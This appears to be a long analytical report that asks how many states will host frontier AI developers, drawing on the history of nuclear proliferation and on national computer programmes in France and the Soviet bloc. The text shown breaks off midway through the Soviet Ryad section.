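# What past national self-sufficiency drives predict about the number of frontier AI developers

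## The question, the terms and who is at the frontier now

A national self-sufficiency programme is a state-backed effort to make a technology at home rather than buy or borrow it from abroad. Governments have run such programmes for nuclear weapons, computers, chips, airliners, rockets and jet engines, often after a foreign supplier refused to sell. Since 2023, dozens of governments have begun similar programmes for artificial intelligence, usually called "sovereign AI". These programmes fund data centres, language models that handle the national language well, and collections of national data.

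Many governments are funding national AI projects, but only two countries have the leading developers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 such projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes virtually all of the world's top-ranked models to companies in the United States and China. The gap might close with time, as it did with the atomic bomb, which two states had in 1950 and nine have now. It might equally stay open. Several western European countries built their own jet airliners in the 1960s, but none of them does so alone today. How many states end up with a leading AI developer depends a good deal on which of these histories AI resembles.

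### What counts as a frontier developer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or close to the highest capability available at the time. A frontier-capable state is one that hosts at least one developer whose own model, trained from scratch rather than adapted from someone else's, is no more than about twelve months behind the best public model. The definition requires training from scratch because anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family. A ministry that tunes Llama on local documents may get a very useful product, but doing so does not give it a frontier developer.

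"Twelve months behind" needs a method of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's lag by taking its score on a common index of tests and counting the days back to when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a lag of 93 days. The method excludes models that developers have not released, so the real lag may well be longer.

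The twelve-month cutoff is a convention, and the number of states that qualify depends on it. If only the best model qualified, the United States would be the only state counted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that every model at the top of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from there. A twelve-month cutoff gives two states. A cutoff of two or three years might add several more, most likely France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk, lists as the notable contributors after the two leaders.

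An independent developer is an organisation that can train and improve its own models without needing another developer's permission or model. One state may host several, so the number of developers can differ from the number of states. The United States has five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI). A treaty negotiator cares mostly about how many states have developers, while somebody worried about a race between laboratories needs to know how many developers there are.

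Assigning developers to states also takes some judgement. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* warns that one model can add to the totals of several countries when its authors work in more than one. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American and supplies its computers. It is more sensible to count it once, as an American developer, though the British government would have some legal power over its staff and offices in Britain.

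### What it takes, and who can withhold it

The first requirement is chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures the computing power they supply, known as compute, in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are about 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceX's AI division, roughly a million for Meta, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.7 million for OpenAI. The uncertainty is wide (Google DeepMind could have had anything from 1 to 2.5 million), and the figures combine research, training and serving customers. Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral trained its largest model on 3,800 Nvidia chips. Those chips are newer and faster than the H100, and the figure covers one training run rather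 than a whole fleet, but the difference in scale is still enormous.

A chip buyer depends on both the chip's designer and governments. The designer, usually Nvidia, decides which orders to fill first. The American government decides which exports to allow. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips in October 2023, and in April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The buyer's own government may also object. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, says Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped production while it waited for import approvals from Beijing and used the freed capacity to make a newer line of chips for American customers.

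The next layer is the data centres that house the chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Amazon and Google also build rival models, which makes it less clear that Anthropic is independent. It still qualifies because it trains its own models and can rent from several suppliers, but a developer with only one supplier would be in a much weaker position. A state can avoid foreign cloud companies by building a national data centre, but it will usually fill it with American chips, which, as CNAS points out, only moves the dependence from the cloud to the chips.

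Electricity is the input the host state controls most, through its grid and planning rules. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if trends at the time continued, the leading machine in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts. Such a machine may never be built, but the projection gives an idea of what a government would have to commit to if it wanted to match the leaders at the end of the decade.

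OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget. Mistral raised €3 billion in September, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Private investors and rich parent companies control this funding in the United States. Elsewhere, a government can provide it instead if it is willing to keep paying every year.

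Researchers are harder to count. A frontier developer needs people who have run very large training jobs and know what goes wrong in them, and much of that knowledge is never published. Employers keep these people with pay and access to chips, and governments use visas to influence where they can work.

Raw data is probably the least exclusive input. According to CNAS's entry on the project, SK Telecom, the lead company in one of South Korea's national model projects, assembled about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) from web pages, program code, books, Korean documents and machine-generated text. A developer can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model, though that model's owner can close the developer's account.

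### The present count

The five American developers already named are the core of the list. Amazon could arguably be counted as a sixth, because Raschka puts its Ergo model, released on 1 December 2026, 177 days behind the frontier.

Moonshot is the clearest Chinese case. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its Intelligence Index, against 53 for the strongest models it then listed from OpenAI and Google and 58 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) names Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the developers it overtook. Z.ai belongs in the same group. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) places its open model, along with those of Xiaomi, Moonshot and DeepSeek, ahead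 of the best European one. The evidence for MiniMax and Alibaba is older. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart of open-weight releases, includes MiniMax among the Chinese firms that had come within about two to three and a half months of the proprietary models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored about as high in Epoch AI's table as a small OpenAI model from that April. This brings the total to about a dozen developers in two states.

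France may be the third state. Mistral trained its Large 4 model from scratch in its own European data centres, and Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, ranks France third in the world because of it. The released model scores 26 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, which Maier gives as tenth of the 23 models compared. The preview scored 38 on an older version, so the two scores are not comparable. Neither the ranking nor the scores can be converted into months of lag, so it is not yet clear whether France passes the twelve-month test.

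Compute is just as concentrated as the frontier developers are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production figures, that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18% or so. These shares are by location, while the 71% held by the five big American companies is by ownership, and it is a coincidence that the two percentages are close. A chip in an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the Gulf's share by location and the company's share by ownership. Past strength in computing has not helped much. Germany, Japan and France used to be among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 they played only marginal roles in the large clusters that serve AI.

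### Fixed thresholds and moving frontiers

Some technological goals stay fixed. A fission bomb that would have worked in 1945 would work today, and the speed needed to reach orbit has not changed since the first satellite. A country that fails to reach such a goal can try again later and face much the same task, however many others have succeeded in the meantime. Other goals move because the leaders keep improving, so a country that falls behind must improve faster than they do to catch up.

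By the definition above, being frontier-capable is a moving goal. On Raschka's measure, a developer that releases nothing new falls one day further behind every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The leaders have also been speeding up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a government bought a tenth of one year's output and then stopped, its purchase would equal 4% of the next year's output and 1.6% of the output of the year after.

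A reasonable objection to treating AI this way is that a government may not care about the frontier at all. It may want a model that translates official documents or helps its programmers, and a goal like that stays fixed while the cost of reaching it falls. Many more states will reach such goals than will keep up with the leaders. The two outcomes need separate forecasts, because a state's success at the easier goal is weak evidence about its chances at the harder one.

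### Base rates and the four outcomes

A base rate is the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded. A forecaster starts from it and adjusts for how the new case differs. Suppose ten states had tried to build some technology and three had succeeded. The base rate is 30%, so if six more states now try, the starting forecast is 6 × 0.3, or about two successes. The forecaster lowers that figure if the new attempts have less money than the old ones, and raises it if the technology has become easier to copy.

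A base rate drawn from so few cases is fragile. One success in five attempts gives 20% and two give 40%, so a dispute over a single case can double the forecast. No successes in five would give zero, which is far too confident. A standard remedy, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns none in five into one in seven, or about 14%. No formula can settle which attempts are comparable or recover forgotten failures, and leaving those failures out biases the base rate upward.

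Politicians tend to call a programme a success when its first machine works, but accountants may call it a failure ten years later. To allow for both verdicts, this report judges success by four separate outcomes, each of which a programme can achieve fully, partly or not at all.

| Outcome | What counts | The equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A working product | The thing does its job for the users it was meant for | A model trained from scratch and in real use |
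| Parity with the leader | It comes close to the best available at the time | A lag of no more than about twelve months |
| Independence from foreign inputs | Production could go on if foreign suppliers stopped selling | Training could go on with chips and equipment made at home |
| Survival | At least one later generation reaches users | Successor models that keep the developer in business |

How much each outcome matters depends on the technology. A crude bomb may deter an enemy almost as well as a refined one, so a nuclear programme can do without parity. Parity matters more for airliners, because an airline has little reason to buy one that burns a fifth more fuel than its rival. Independence is nearly always a matter of degree, and CNAS judges that not even the United States fully controls the inputs to frontier AI, because it relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas. A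 company can also achieve some of the four outcomes without the others. Mistral has a working product and has outlived its first generation of models, but it falls well short of independence because it trains on Nvidia's chips, and its parity with the leaders is still in doubt.

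## Nuclear weapons programmes

The atomic bomb is the best documented case of states trying to build a technology that its owners would not sell them. Most of the attempts ended long ago, so we can count how many succeeded. Bleek (2017) reviewed each country's nuclear history in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* and found that about 31 had at least explored a weapons programme, 17 had launched one and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. The success rate is therefore about a third among countries that at least explored a programme and nearly three fifths among those that launched one.

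### Exploring, pursuing and acquiring

Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), based on Bleek's data, defines the three stages. A state explores (or "considers") nuclear weapons when its leaders look into whether a bomb is possible and desirable, or build up relevant skills, without setting up a dedicated programme. It pursues them when it has an active programme to acquire weapons or to be able to make them at short notice. It possesses them when it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver to a target.

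Under these definitions, a government that wanted only the ability to build a bomb quickly counts as a pursuer, and then as a failure even if it gained that ability. A nuclear test is neither necessary nor sufficient for possession. Israel counts as a possessor although it has never admitted to having weapons. India exploded a device in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke, who compiled a rival dataset, hold that it refrained from making weapons until the late 1980s. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their territory in 1991 but never had operational control of them, so Our World in Data leaves them out. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The History of Nuclear Proliferation*, includes them among the countries that gave up arsenals, which would raise the total from 10 to 13.

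Accounts of Bleek's paper also differ on the number of launched programmes. Harvard's Belfer Center, which published it, gives 17. A June 2017 summary on another research centre's site gives 16, as does Gudbergsdottir in a news item for the Middlebury Institute, where Bleek teaches. The higher figure has some independent support from the political scientist Jacques Hymans, whose own count of dedicated weapons projects in *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) also adds up to 17 launched and ten successful. Using 16 would raise the success rate from 59% to 63%, which matters much less than the choice of denominator.

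### Which states count as having tried

| States that count as having tried | Number | Acquired weapons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that explored a programme | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| All that launched one | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| All that launched one, except the United States | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| Launched before 1970, by Hymans's count | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Launched since 1970, by Hymans's count | 10 | 3 | 30% |

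The 32% rate makes the bomb look much harder to build than it is. Of the 21 states that explored the idea and ended up without weapons, 14 never launched a programme, so they dropped out before they had seriously tested their engineers. The other seven launched one but did not finish it.

It makes sense to exclude the United States from a forecast about followers, because every later government knew that a bomb would work, while the United States spent heavily before anyone knew. Excluding it lowers the rate by only three points, but makes the remaining cases more comparable.

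If ten more governments were exploring a technology that resembled the bomb, about three would succeed at the rate in the first row. If all ten had already launched programmes, five or six would succeed at the rate in the third row. An AI forecaster therefore has to look at what a government is paying for. Funding a model trained from scratch counts as launching a programme, while publishing a national AI strategy is closer to exploring.

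A harder problem is that the 56% average combines two periods with very different success rates, as the last two rows of the table show. If the date of launch made no difference, the chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes would be 120 in 19,448, or about 0.6%. Hymans presumably knew the outcomes when he chose 1970 as the dividing line, so this figure overstates the evidence a little, but the decline is too large to dismiss. The early projects took about seven years on average to succeed, and the three later successes (presumably those of South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) took about 17. Iran's project, one of the ten later ones, was still unresolved when Hymans wrote, but its success would raise the later rate to only 40%.

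### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told a news conference that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In a later answer he spoke of 15, 20 or 25 during the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He had given a similar warning in a 1960 election debate, citing indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of the next presidential term in 1964 (Carnegie Endowment 2003). The actual number was five at the end of 1964 and six at the end of 1975, or seven if India's test counts.

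The 1963 forecast was based on a secret memorandum that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent Kennedy a month earlier. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces its main table. McNamara thought that eight more states might acquire weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected that many others could follow, because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. Only China and Israel had weapons by 1973. India and South Africa acquired them later, and the other four never did.

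McNamara's table lists how many years each country was from a first test and how strongly it wanted the bomb. The number of years was a poor guide to which countries would build one. He put Canada one to two years away, Sweden two to three, West Germany four to five, and Italy and Japan five to six, and none of them ever tested a weapon. His estimates of motivation were a much better guide. He rated four countries as having high or moderate-to-high motivation (China, Israel, Egypt and France, which had already tested a weapon), and all but Egypt have nuclear weapons today. Of the ten he rated low or very low, only India went on to acquire them. But he noted that India's motivation would depend on China, which tested its first bomb the following year.

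American intelligence agencies made the same distinction in June 1963. According to Lavoy, they judged in *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* that eight countries besides France had the resources to build an operational force within a decade, but that probably only China had started. Kennedy's figures make most sense as a count of states that could have built a bomb. Later analysts did better by asking which states wanted one. In a 1966 estimate, they named India as the only country likely to start a programme soon, and Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the most likely to want weapons within ten years. India, Pakistan and South Africa eventually built them, although the analysts wrongly thought that South Africa would need substantial foreign help.

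Kennedy hoped to prove his warning wrong, so it would be unfair to score it as an ordinary forecast. His administration negotiated a ban on atmospheric tests and proposed a shared Atlantic nuclear force to make a national one less attractive to the Germans. The shared force was never created. Lavoy argues that non-proliferation became a top priority under President Johnson and that this considerably slowed the spread of weapons. Policy may therefore explain part of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, although it is hard to say how much.

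### Allies, treaties and suppliers

Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department, described the decision to build a bomb as a "complex politico-military calculus" made at the highest level. He wrote this in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (1964), a month after China's first test, when many officials in Washington were worrying about which country would be next. The countries that later gave up their programmes had made that calculation in quite different circumstances.

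South Korea and Taiwan both started nuclear weapons programmes despite relying on American protection, perhaps because neither was sure that the protection would last. The United States had kept nuclear weapons in both since 1958. Taiwan's programme began in 1964, the year of the Chinese test, and South Korea's in 1970, as Washington was preparing to withdraw some of its troops. Because both countries relied on American protection, the United States could threaten to end it, and under American pressure South Korea stopped by 1981 and Taiwan in 1988. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, code each potential nuclear state by the threat it faced, its power relative to its enemies and the protection it had from allies. Pakistan and North Korea faced serious threats and had no protector they could trust as much, which also left outsiders with less influence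 over them.

Sweden fits this account badly. It was neutral, so it had no formal guarantee to lose, and by McNamara's estimate it was closer to a test than West Germany or Japan. State Department analysts, in reports edited by William Burr, thought it likely to build nuclear weapons, but it never did. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery reviews why nuclear technology has spread so little and groups Sweden with Japan, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany as states that never went beyond exploring nuclear weapons, largely because they lacked a clear motive. He concedes that motivation is hard to study. A country's not building the bomb doesn't prove that it didn't want one, but the lack of technical obstacles in Sweden makes the explanation more believable there.

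The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, which some people now propose as a model for AI. In return they kept the right to civil nuclear technology. The treaty did not stop the states that most wanted a bomb. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined and ran secret programmes, and Pakistan never joined. An essay on the history site Bunk argues that the early treaty was a weak barrier because it lacked effective verification and several states with active programmes stayed outside it. Hymans thinks the treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when Western governments began to enforce wider export controls, at least twenty years after the slowdown had started.

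The treaty probably mattered more to governments that were undecided. According to Lavoy, Egypt signed in 1968 in the hope that Israel would too. Israel did not, but the reasoning is sensible, because a state can give up the bomb more easily if its rivals make the same promise. American analysts in 1985 thought that almost all the changes of the previous decade had raised the cost of building a weapon and reduced the expected gain. Earlier analysts seem to have been about right when they wrote, in declassified estimates collected by the National Security Archive (2005), that agreements could restrain national programmes but could not stop a determined government from starting one.

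Suppliers could also refuse to sell. In the 1970s France promised both South Korea and Pakistan help with reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. India's 1974 test made exporters more cautious, and neither deal went through. South Korea had few alternatives it could pursue without angering the United States. Pakistan found an alternative through the metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who had worked at a Dutch enrichment plant and brought centrifuge designs home. Khan later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, according to *Proliferation, Nuclear* in the Encyclopedia of Military Science.

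Although supplier controls did not stop Khan's trade, Montgomery argues that the trade slowed the bomb's spread. The stolen design was incomplete, and the European firm that owned it had already abandoned it. It used a long rotor running at speeds where vibration is hard to control, and Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own to pursue it. The controls could not prevent these programmes, but they helped to expose them because buyers of the same parts were easy to trace. By 2000 American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 officials intercepted a ship, the BBC China, after following its cargo from the factory.

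### Bad managers and small teams

Hymans thinks the slowdown had mainly domestic causes. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers to cooperate, admit mistakes and tell their superiors what is not working. They do this when managers respect their professional judgement. Most of the early nuclear powers could manage people this way, and Hymans includes the Soviet Union, where physicists kept a surprising amount of autonomy even under Stalin. In later candidates, officials more often feared their ruler, who tried to get results with threats and rewards.

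Iraq is Hymans's most detailed case. Its programme made some progress in the early 1980s under the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. In 1987 Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), discussing Hymans's evidence, adds that Kamel abruptly replaced Iraq's earlier enrichment method with centrifuges and exposed the project to foreign attention by buying on the black market. Iraq spent ten years and $1 billion without making any weapons-grade uranium.

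Libya had money but fewer technical people. It bought everything Khan offered, and after it gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Montgomery suggests that Libya may also have wanted the programme partly as something to bargain with, which would have given it less reason to make the machines work.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, studied the technology of weapons programmes rather than their management and reached a much less reassuring conclusion. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s gas centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. A centrifuge concentrates it by spinning uranium gas very fast, so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Each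 machine achieves only a little, so engineers connect many of them. Kemp drew on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries. According to a news report, Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 that succeeded with minimal technical and human resources.

According to a passage from Kemp's article reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), early enrichment work used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, whereas a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build such a plant, perhaps for as little as $20 million in 2014.

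Hymans and Kemp disagree less than they seem to, because Kemp describes what a competent small team can do, while Hymans explains why a ruler with plenty of money may not have one. Pakistan's programme partly supports both. Kemp estimates that its centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for simple domestic designs, so the imported design and poor oversight slowed the project, but it still succeeded. If Kemp is right about the technology, export controls will not keep the number of nuclear states low for ever, and governments that want it to stay low should give more attention to motives, as he recommends.

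Each argument has weaknesses. A list of countries that built centrifuges includes only those able to organise the work, and enriched uranium is not yet a weapon. Hymans admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure, and it is easy to judge a programme's management by its results instead. For example, he credits China's success to the Communist Party keeping Mao at a distance for just long enough, which would have been hard to predict. The Gulf War also ended Iraq's programme before anyone could see whether it would have failed on its own. North Korea is the hardest case for his argument, because few governments are more coercive and yet it now has a working arsenal. Hymans pointed out in 2012 that its first test had fizzled and its second had not worked properly either, but North Korea kept testing, so bad management seems to have delayed the programme without stopping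 it.

### Latency

Far more states have nuclear latency, meaning they could build a bomb quickly but have not done so, than the nine that have weapons. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that more than 40 countries could build a bomb, according to Military Periscope's *Nuclear Weapons/Warheads*.

A latent state gets part of the benefit of a bomb with far fewer drawbacks. Its enemies have to consider that it might build one in a crisis, and its allies have a reason to keep their promises. It avoids the sanctions and diplomatic isolation that a test would bring, and its neighbours have less reason to start programmes of their own. The decision is also easy to reverse in either direction. Japan and Germany can keep civil nuclear expertise in case American protection fails, without deciding in advance whether they would ever use it. Some analysts now recommend a similar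 position for Europe in AI.

The NPT leaves plenty of room for nuclear latency, because it allows states to run reactors and enrich uranium under inspection. In 1963, before the treaty existed, American analysts expected India and Japan to continue peaceful programmes that would shorten the time needed to build a weapon. It is less clear that latency is stable. *Spreading Temptation* uses data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements and finds that countries receiving even apparently harmless help, such as training for scientists, became more likely to seek weapons and to acquire them. But most latent states have stayed latent for decades. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* shows that more than a dozen countries were considering or pursuing weapons in the late 1970s and that almost all of them stopped.

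Latency also affects how the success rates should be read. Argentina and Brazil acquired much of the technology, then gave up their limited programmes because, in Montgomery's view, they had no clear reason to continue. Counting them as failures is correct for measuring how many states have the bomb, but would be misleading as evidence of how many could build it.

### What a fixed threshold did for latecomers

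The technical threshold for building a bomb was fixed, and it became easier to reach over time. Kemp observes that weapons technology stayed the same while states grew steadily more capable. States could therefore start late without much disadvantage, and North Korea first tested a bomb 61 years after Hiroshima. The later successful projects took 17 years on average, but even that was acceptable because a bomb finished in year 17 would still do what its planners had wanted in year one.

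Latecomers did not need parity either. Russia and the United States have thousands of warheads, while most of the other nuclear states have dozens or a few hundred. On the four outcomes set out earlier, all ten programmes produced a working weapon, but only the Soviet Union's came close to the leader. Independence varied, from Britain, which had helped with the original American project, to Pakistan, which relied on foreign parts for years. Nine of the ten arsenals survive, and South Africa chose to dismantle the other. It had built six bombs and begun a seventh, according to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*.

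A frontier AI developer would not have this much time. If it took 17 years to match the models that led the field when it started, it would be 17 years behind. The nuclear rate of 56% therefore probably overstates the chance of success for a state that has already launched an AI programme.

The rate at which exploring states launched programmes may be too low for frontier AI, however. Fourteen of the 31 states that explored nuclear weapons never launched a programme, and many of those able to build a weapon had reasons specific to weapons, such as allied pressure or doubts about whether they would ever use one. No treaty forbids a country to train a large model, and the model may earn money. Compared with nuclear weapons, a larger share of the governments that explore building frontier AI will probably try, and a smaller share of those that try will probably succeed.

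## Computer programmes in France, the Soviet bloc and Brazil

Unlike building an atomic bomb, matching the leading computers was a goal that kept changing. IBM, the American company that led the industry, announced its System/360 in 1964, followed it with the System/370 in 1970 and launched its personal computer in 1981. The later bomb programmes took 17 years on average. A state that started in 1964 and took that long to match the System/360 would have finished in the year the personal computer went on sale.

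The System/360 also made it harder for customers to switch suppliers. Most earlier computers could run only programs written for that model, so a customer who outgrew one had to rewrite its programs. A program written for a small System/360 model would also run on a large one. Once customers had built up libraries of these programs, a rival had to either persuade them to rewrite everything or build machines that could run IBM's software.

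To catch up with the leader in computing, France backed a single national company, the Soviet bloc copied IBM's design, and Brazil reserved part of its home market for local firms. All three produced working computers, but none caught up.

### France's national champion

France's largest computer maker in the early 1960s, the Compagnie des Machines Bull, ran short of money while competing with IBM. The French government failed to arrange a rescue at home, and in 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Bull. In 1966, the US government refused to let France import large computers from Control Data, an American company whose 6600 was the fastest machine in the world. The French Atomic Energy Commission wanted the computers partly to design a hydrogen bomb, which the United States did not want France to have.

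De Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, its computing plan, the same year. Kuo (2022), in *Plan Calcul*, a history based on the programme's archives, places it within his foreign policy of seeking independence from both superpowers. Robert Galley, who ran the plan, had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. Officials had to justify passing over Bull, which had the most experience but now belonged largely to Americans. They instead arranged for two smaller French firms to merge at the end of 1966 as the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII).

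The American refusal explains the timing of the plan better than its content. CII concentrated on medium-sized machines for offices and public administration, which France could already buy from IBM. Officials were still discussing a larger model, the P4, in December 1967, according to the files Kuo cites. France tested its hydrogen bomb in August 1968, before CII had supplied a replacement for the Control Data machines. So the refusal did little to stop the bomb, but it helped persuade the French government to spend heavily on computers for other purposes.

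The plan had over one billion francs for 1967 to 1971, including 460 million in state subsidies. A billion francs was worth about $200 million at the time. *Fortune* magazine had put the cost of IBM's System/360 at $5 billion. Most of that went on factories and on machines that IBM rented to customers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but CII was clearly trying to compete on a small fraction of IBM's budget. CII began by making a Californian company's design under licence so that it would have something to sell quickly.

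Kuo's main argument is that the state ended up taking the risks. In the French tradition, an arsenal makes weapons for the state, which pays for the work, directs it and buys the product. The planners wanted to avoid this arrangement and hoped that private shareholders would run CII as an ordinary industrial business and that companies would choose its computers on their merits. But the government became the programme's source of funds, its entrepreneur and its client, and the commercial venture became what Kuo calls a state information technology arsenal.

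Public buyers were central to this change. The files for 1968 include papers on which computers the Ministry of Equipment and the air traffic control service should buy, and the officials responsible for Plan Calcul took part in the correspondence. Officials who had to buy from CII gave up whatever IBM would have done better, which amounted to a further subsidy that appeared in no budget. CII also learned little from guaranteed orders about what a bank or a factory would pay for. The state was revising its agreement with the company in January 1969, less than two years after signing it.

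A computer industry can still succeed with public orders. Tigre and Botelho (1999) note in *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge* that no country has become an important player in the industry without some government support. The American armed forces paid for much of the early development of computers, and IBM learned a great deal from building the machines for a national air defence network. IBM could then use what it learned to serve thousands of commercial customers. CII had a much smaller home market, and IBM was already selling to most of it.

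The French government responded by looking for a larger market. In 1973 CII joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a venture called Unidata. The partners would divide the work of developing a single range of computers and sell it across Europe. This made economic sense because each partner would pay for only part of the range. But it also required France to depend on foreign companies, although they were European. One of CII's main French shareholders, which competed with Siemens in other markets, disliked the alliance.

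Unidata lasted about two years. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing became president in 1974, and in 1975 his government decided to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, the successor to the company that General Electric had taken over. French owners would hold a majority, but many of the designs would come from the American company Honeywell. The decision ended both Unidata and Plan Calcul. Two journalists, Jean-Michel Quatrepoint and Jacques Jublin, called it an assassination in the title of their 1976 book. They had a point, since Unidata had barely begun to sell its machines. But nine years after the programme for national independence began, the government had concluded that it needed an American partner.

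### The Soviet bloc's copy of IBM

CII also had a small part in the Soviet bloc's programme. In 1970 it licensed one of its designs to Hungary, which used it for the smallest computer in a range called the Unified System, or Ryad. Most of the other models followed IBM's System/360. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) describes the family as "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's system, meaning that engineers worked out how the original functioned and built their own version.

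Sources give different dates for Moscow's decision to copy IBM. According to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, published by the American research institute RAND, a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked the decision in about 1964. The official history dates it to December 1969, when the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Hungary, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia signed a cooperation agreement. Several groups had begun their own copies in between. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum describes a 1966 report in which a leading Moscow institute, headed by the designer Sergei Lebedev, set out plans for the new range and discussed IBM's as a precedent. Settling on a common plan may therefore have taken up to five years, during which IBM was already delivering machines.

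Soviet planners had good reasons to copy IBM's design. Soviet factories made many incompatible computers, mostly for scientific work, and users often modified them, so even two machines of the same model could not always share programs. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) explains that the planners wanted to save development time and to make eastern Europe less dependent on Western suppliers. IBM had already shown that its design would work and that customers wanted it, and a huge amount of software was available for it. The Soviet Union legally owned some IBM machines, which entitled it to join SHARE, a group through which IBM's customers exchanged programs.

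### What the copyists gained and what it cost

A computer can be copied at several levels. The most basic for compatibility is the instruction set, the list of operations that programs can use. IBM published much of this information, and the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concludes that IBM's open and proprietary documents helped the Ryad engineers more than the IBM computers they studied. The next level, the microcode, which translates each instruction into steps for the circuits, was harder to copy. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, so IBM's microcode was practically useless and the engineers had to write their own.

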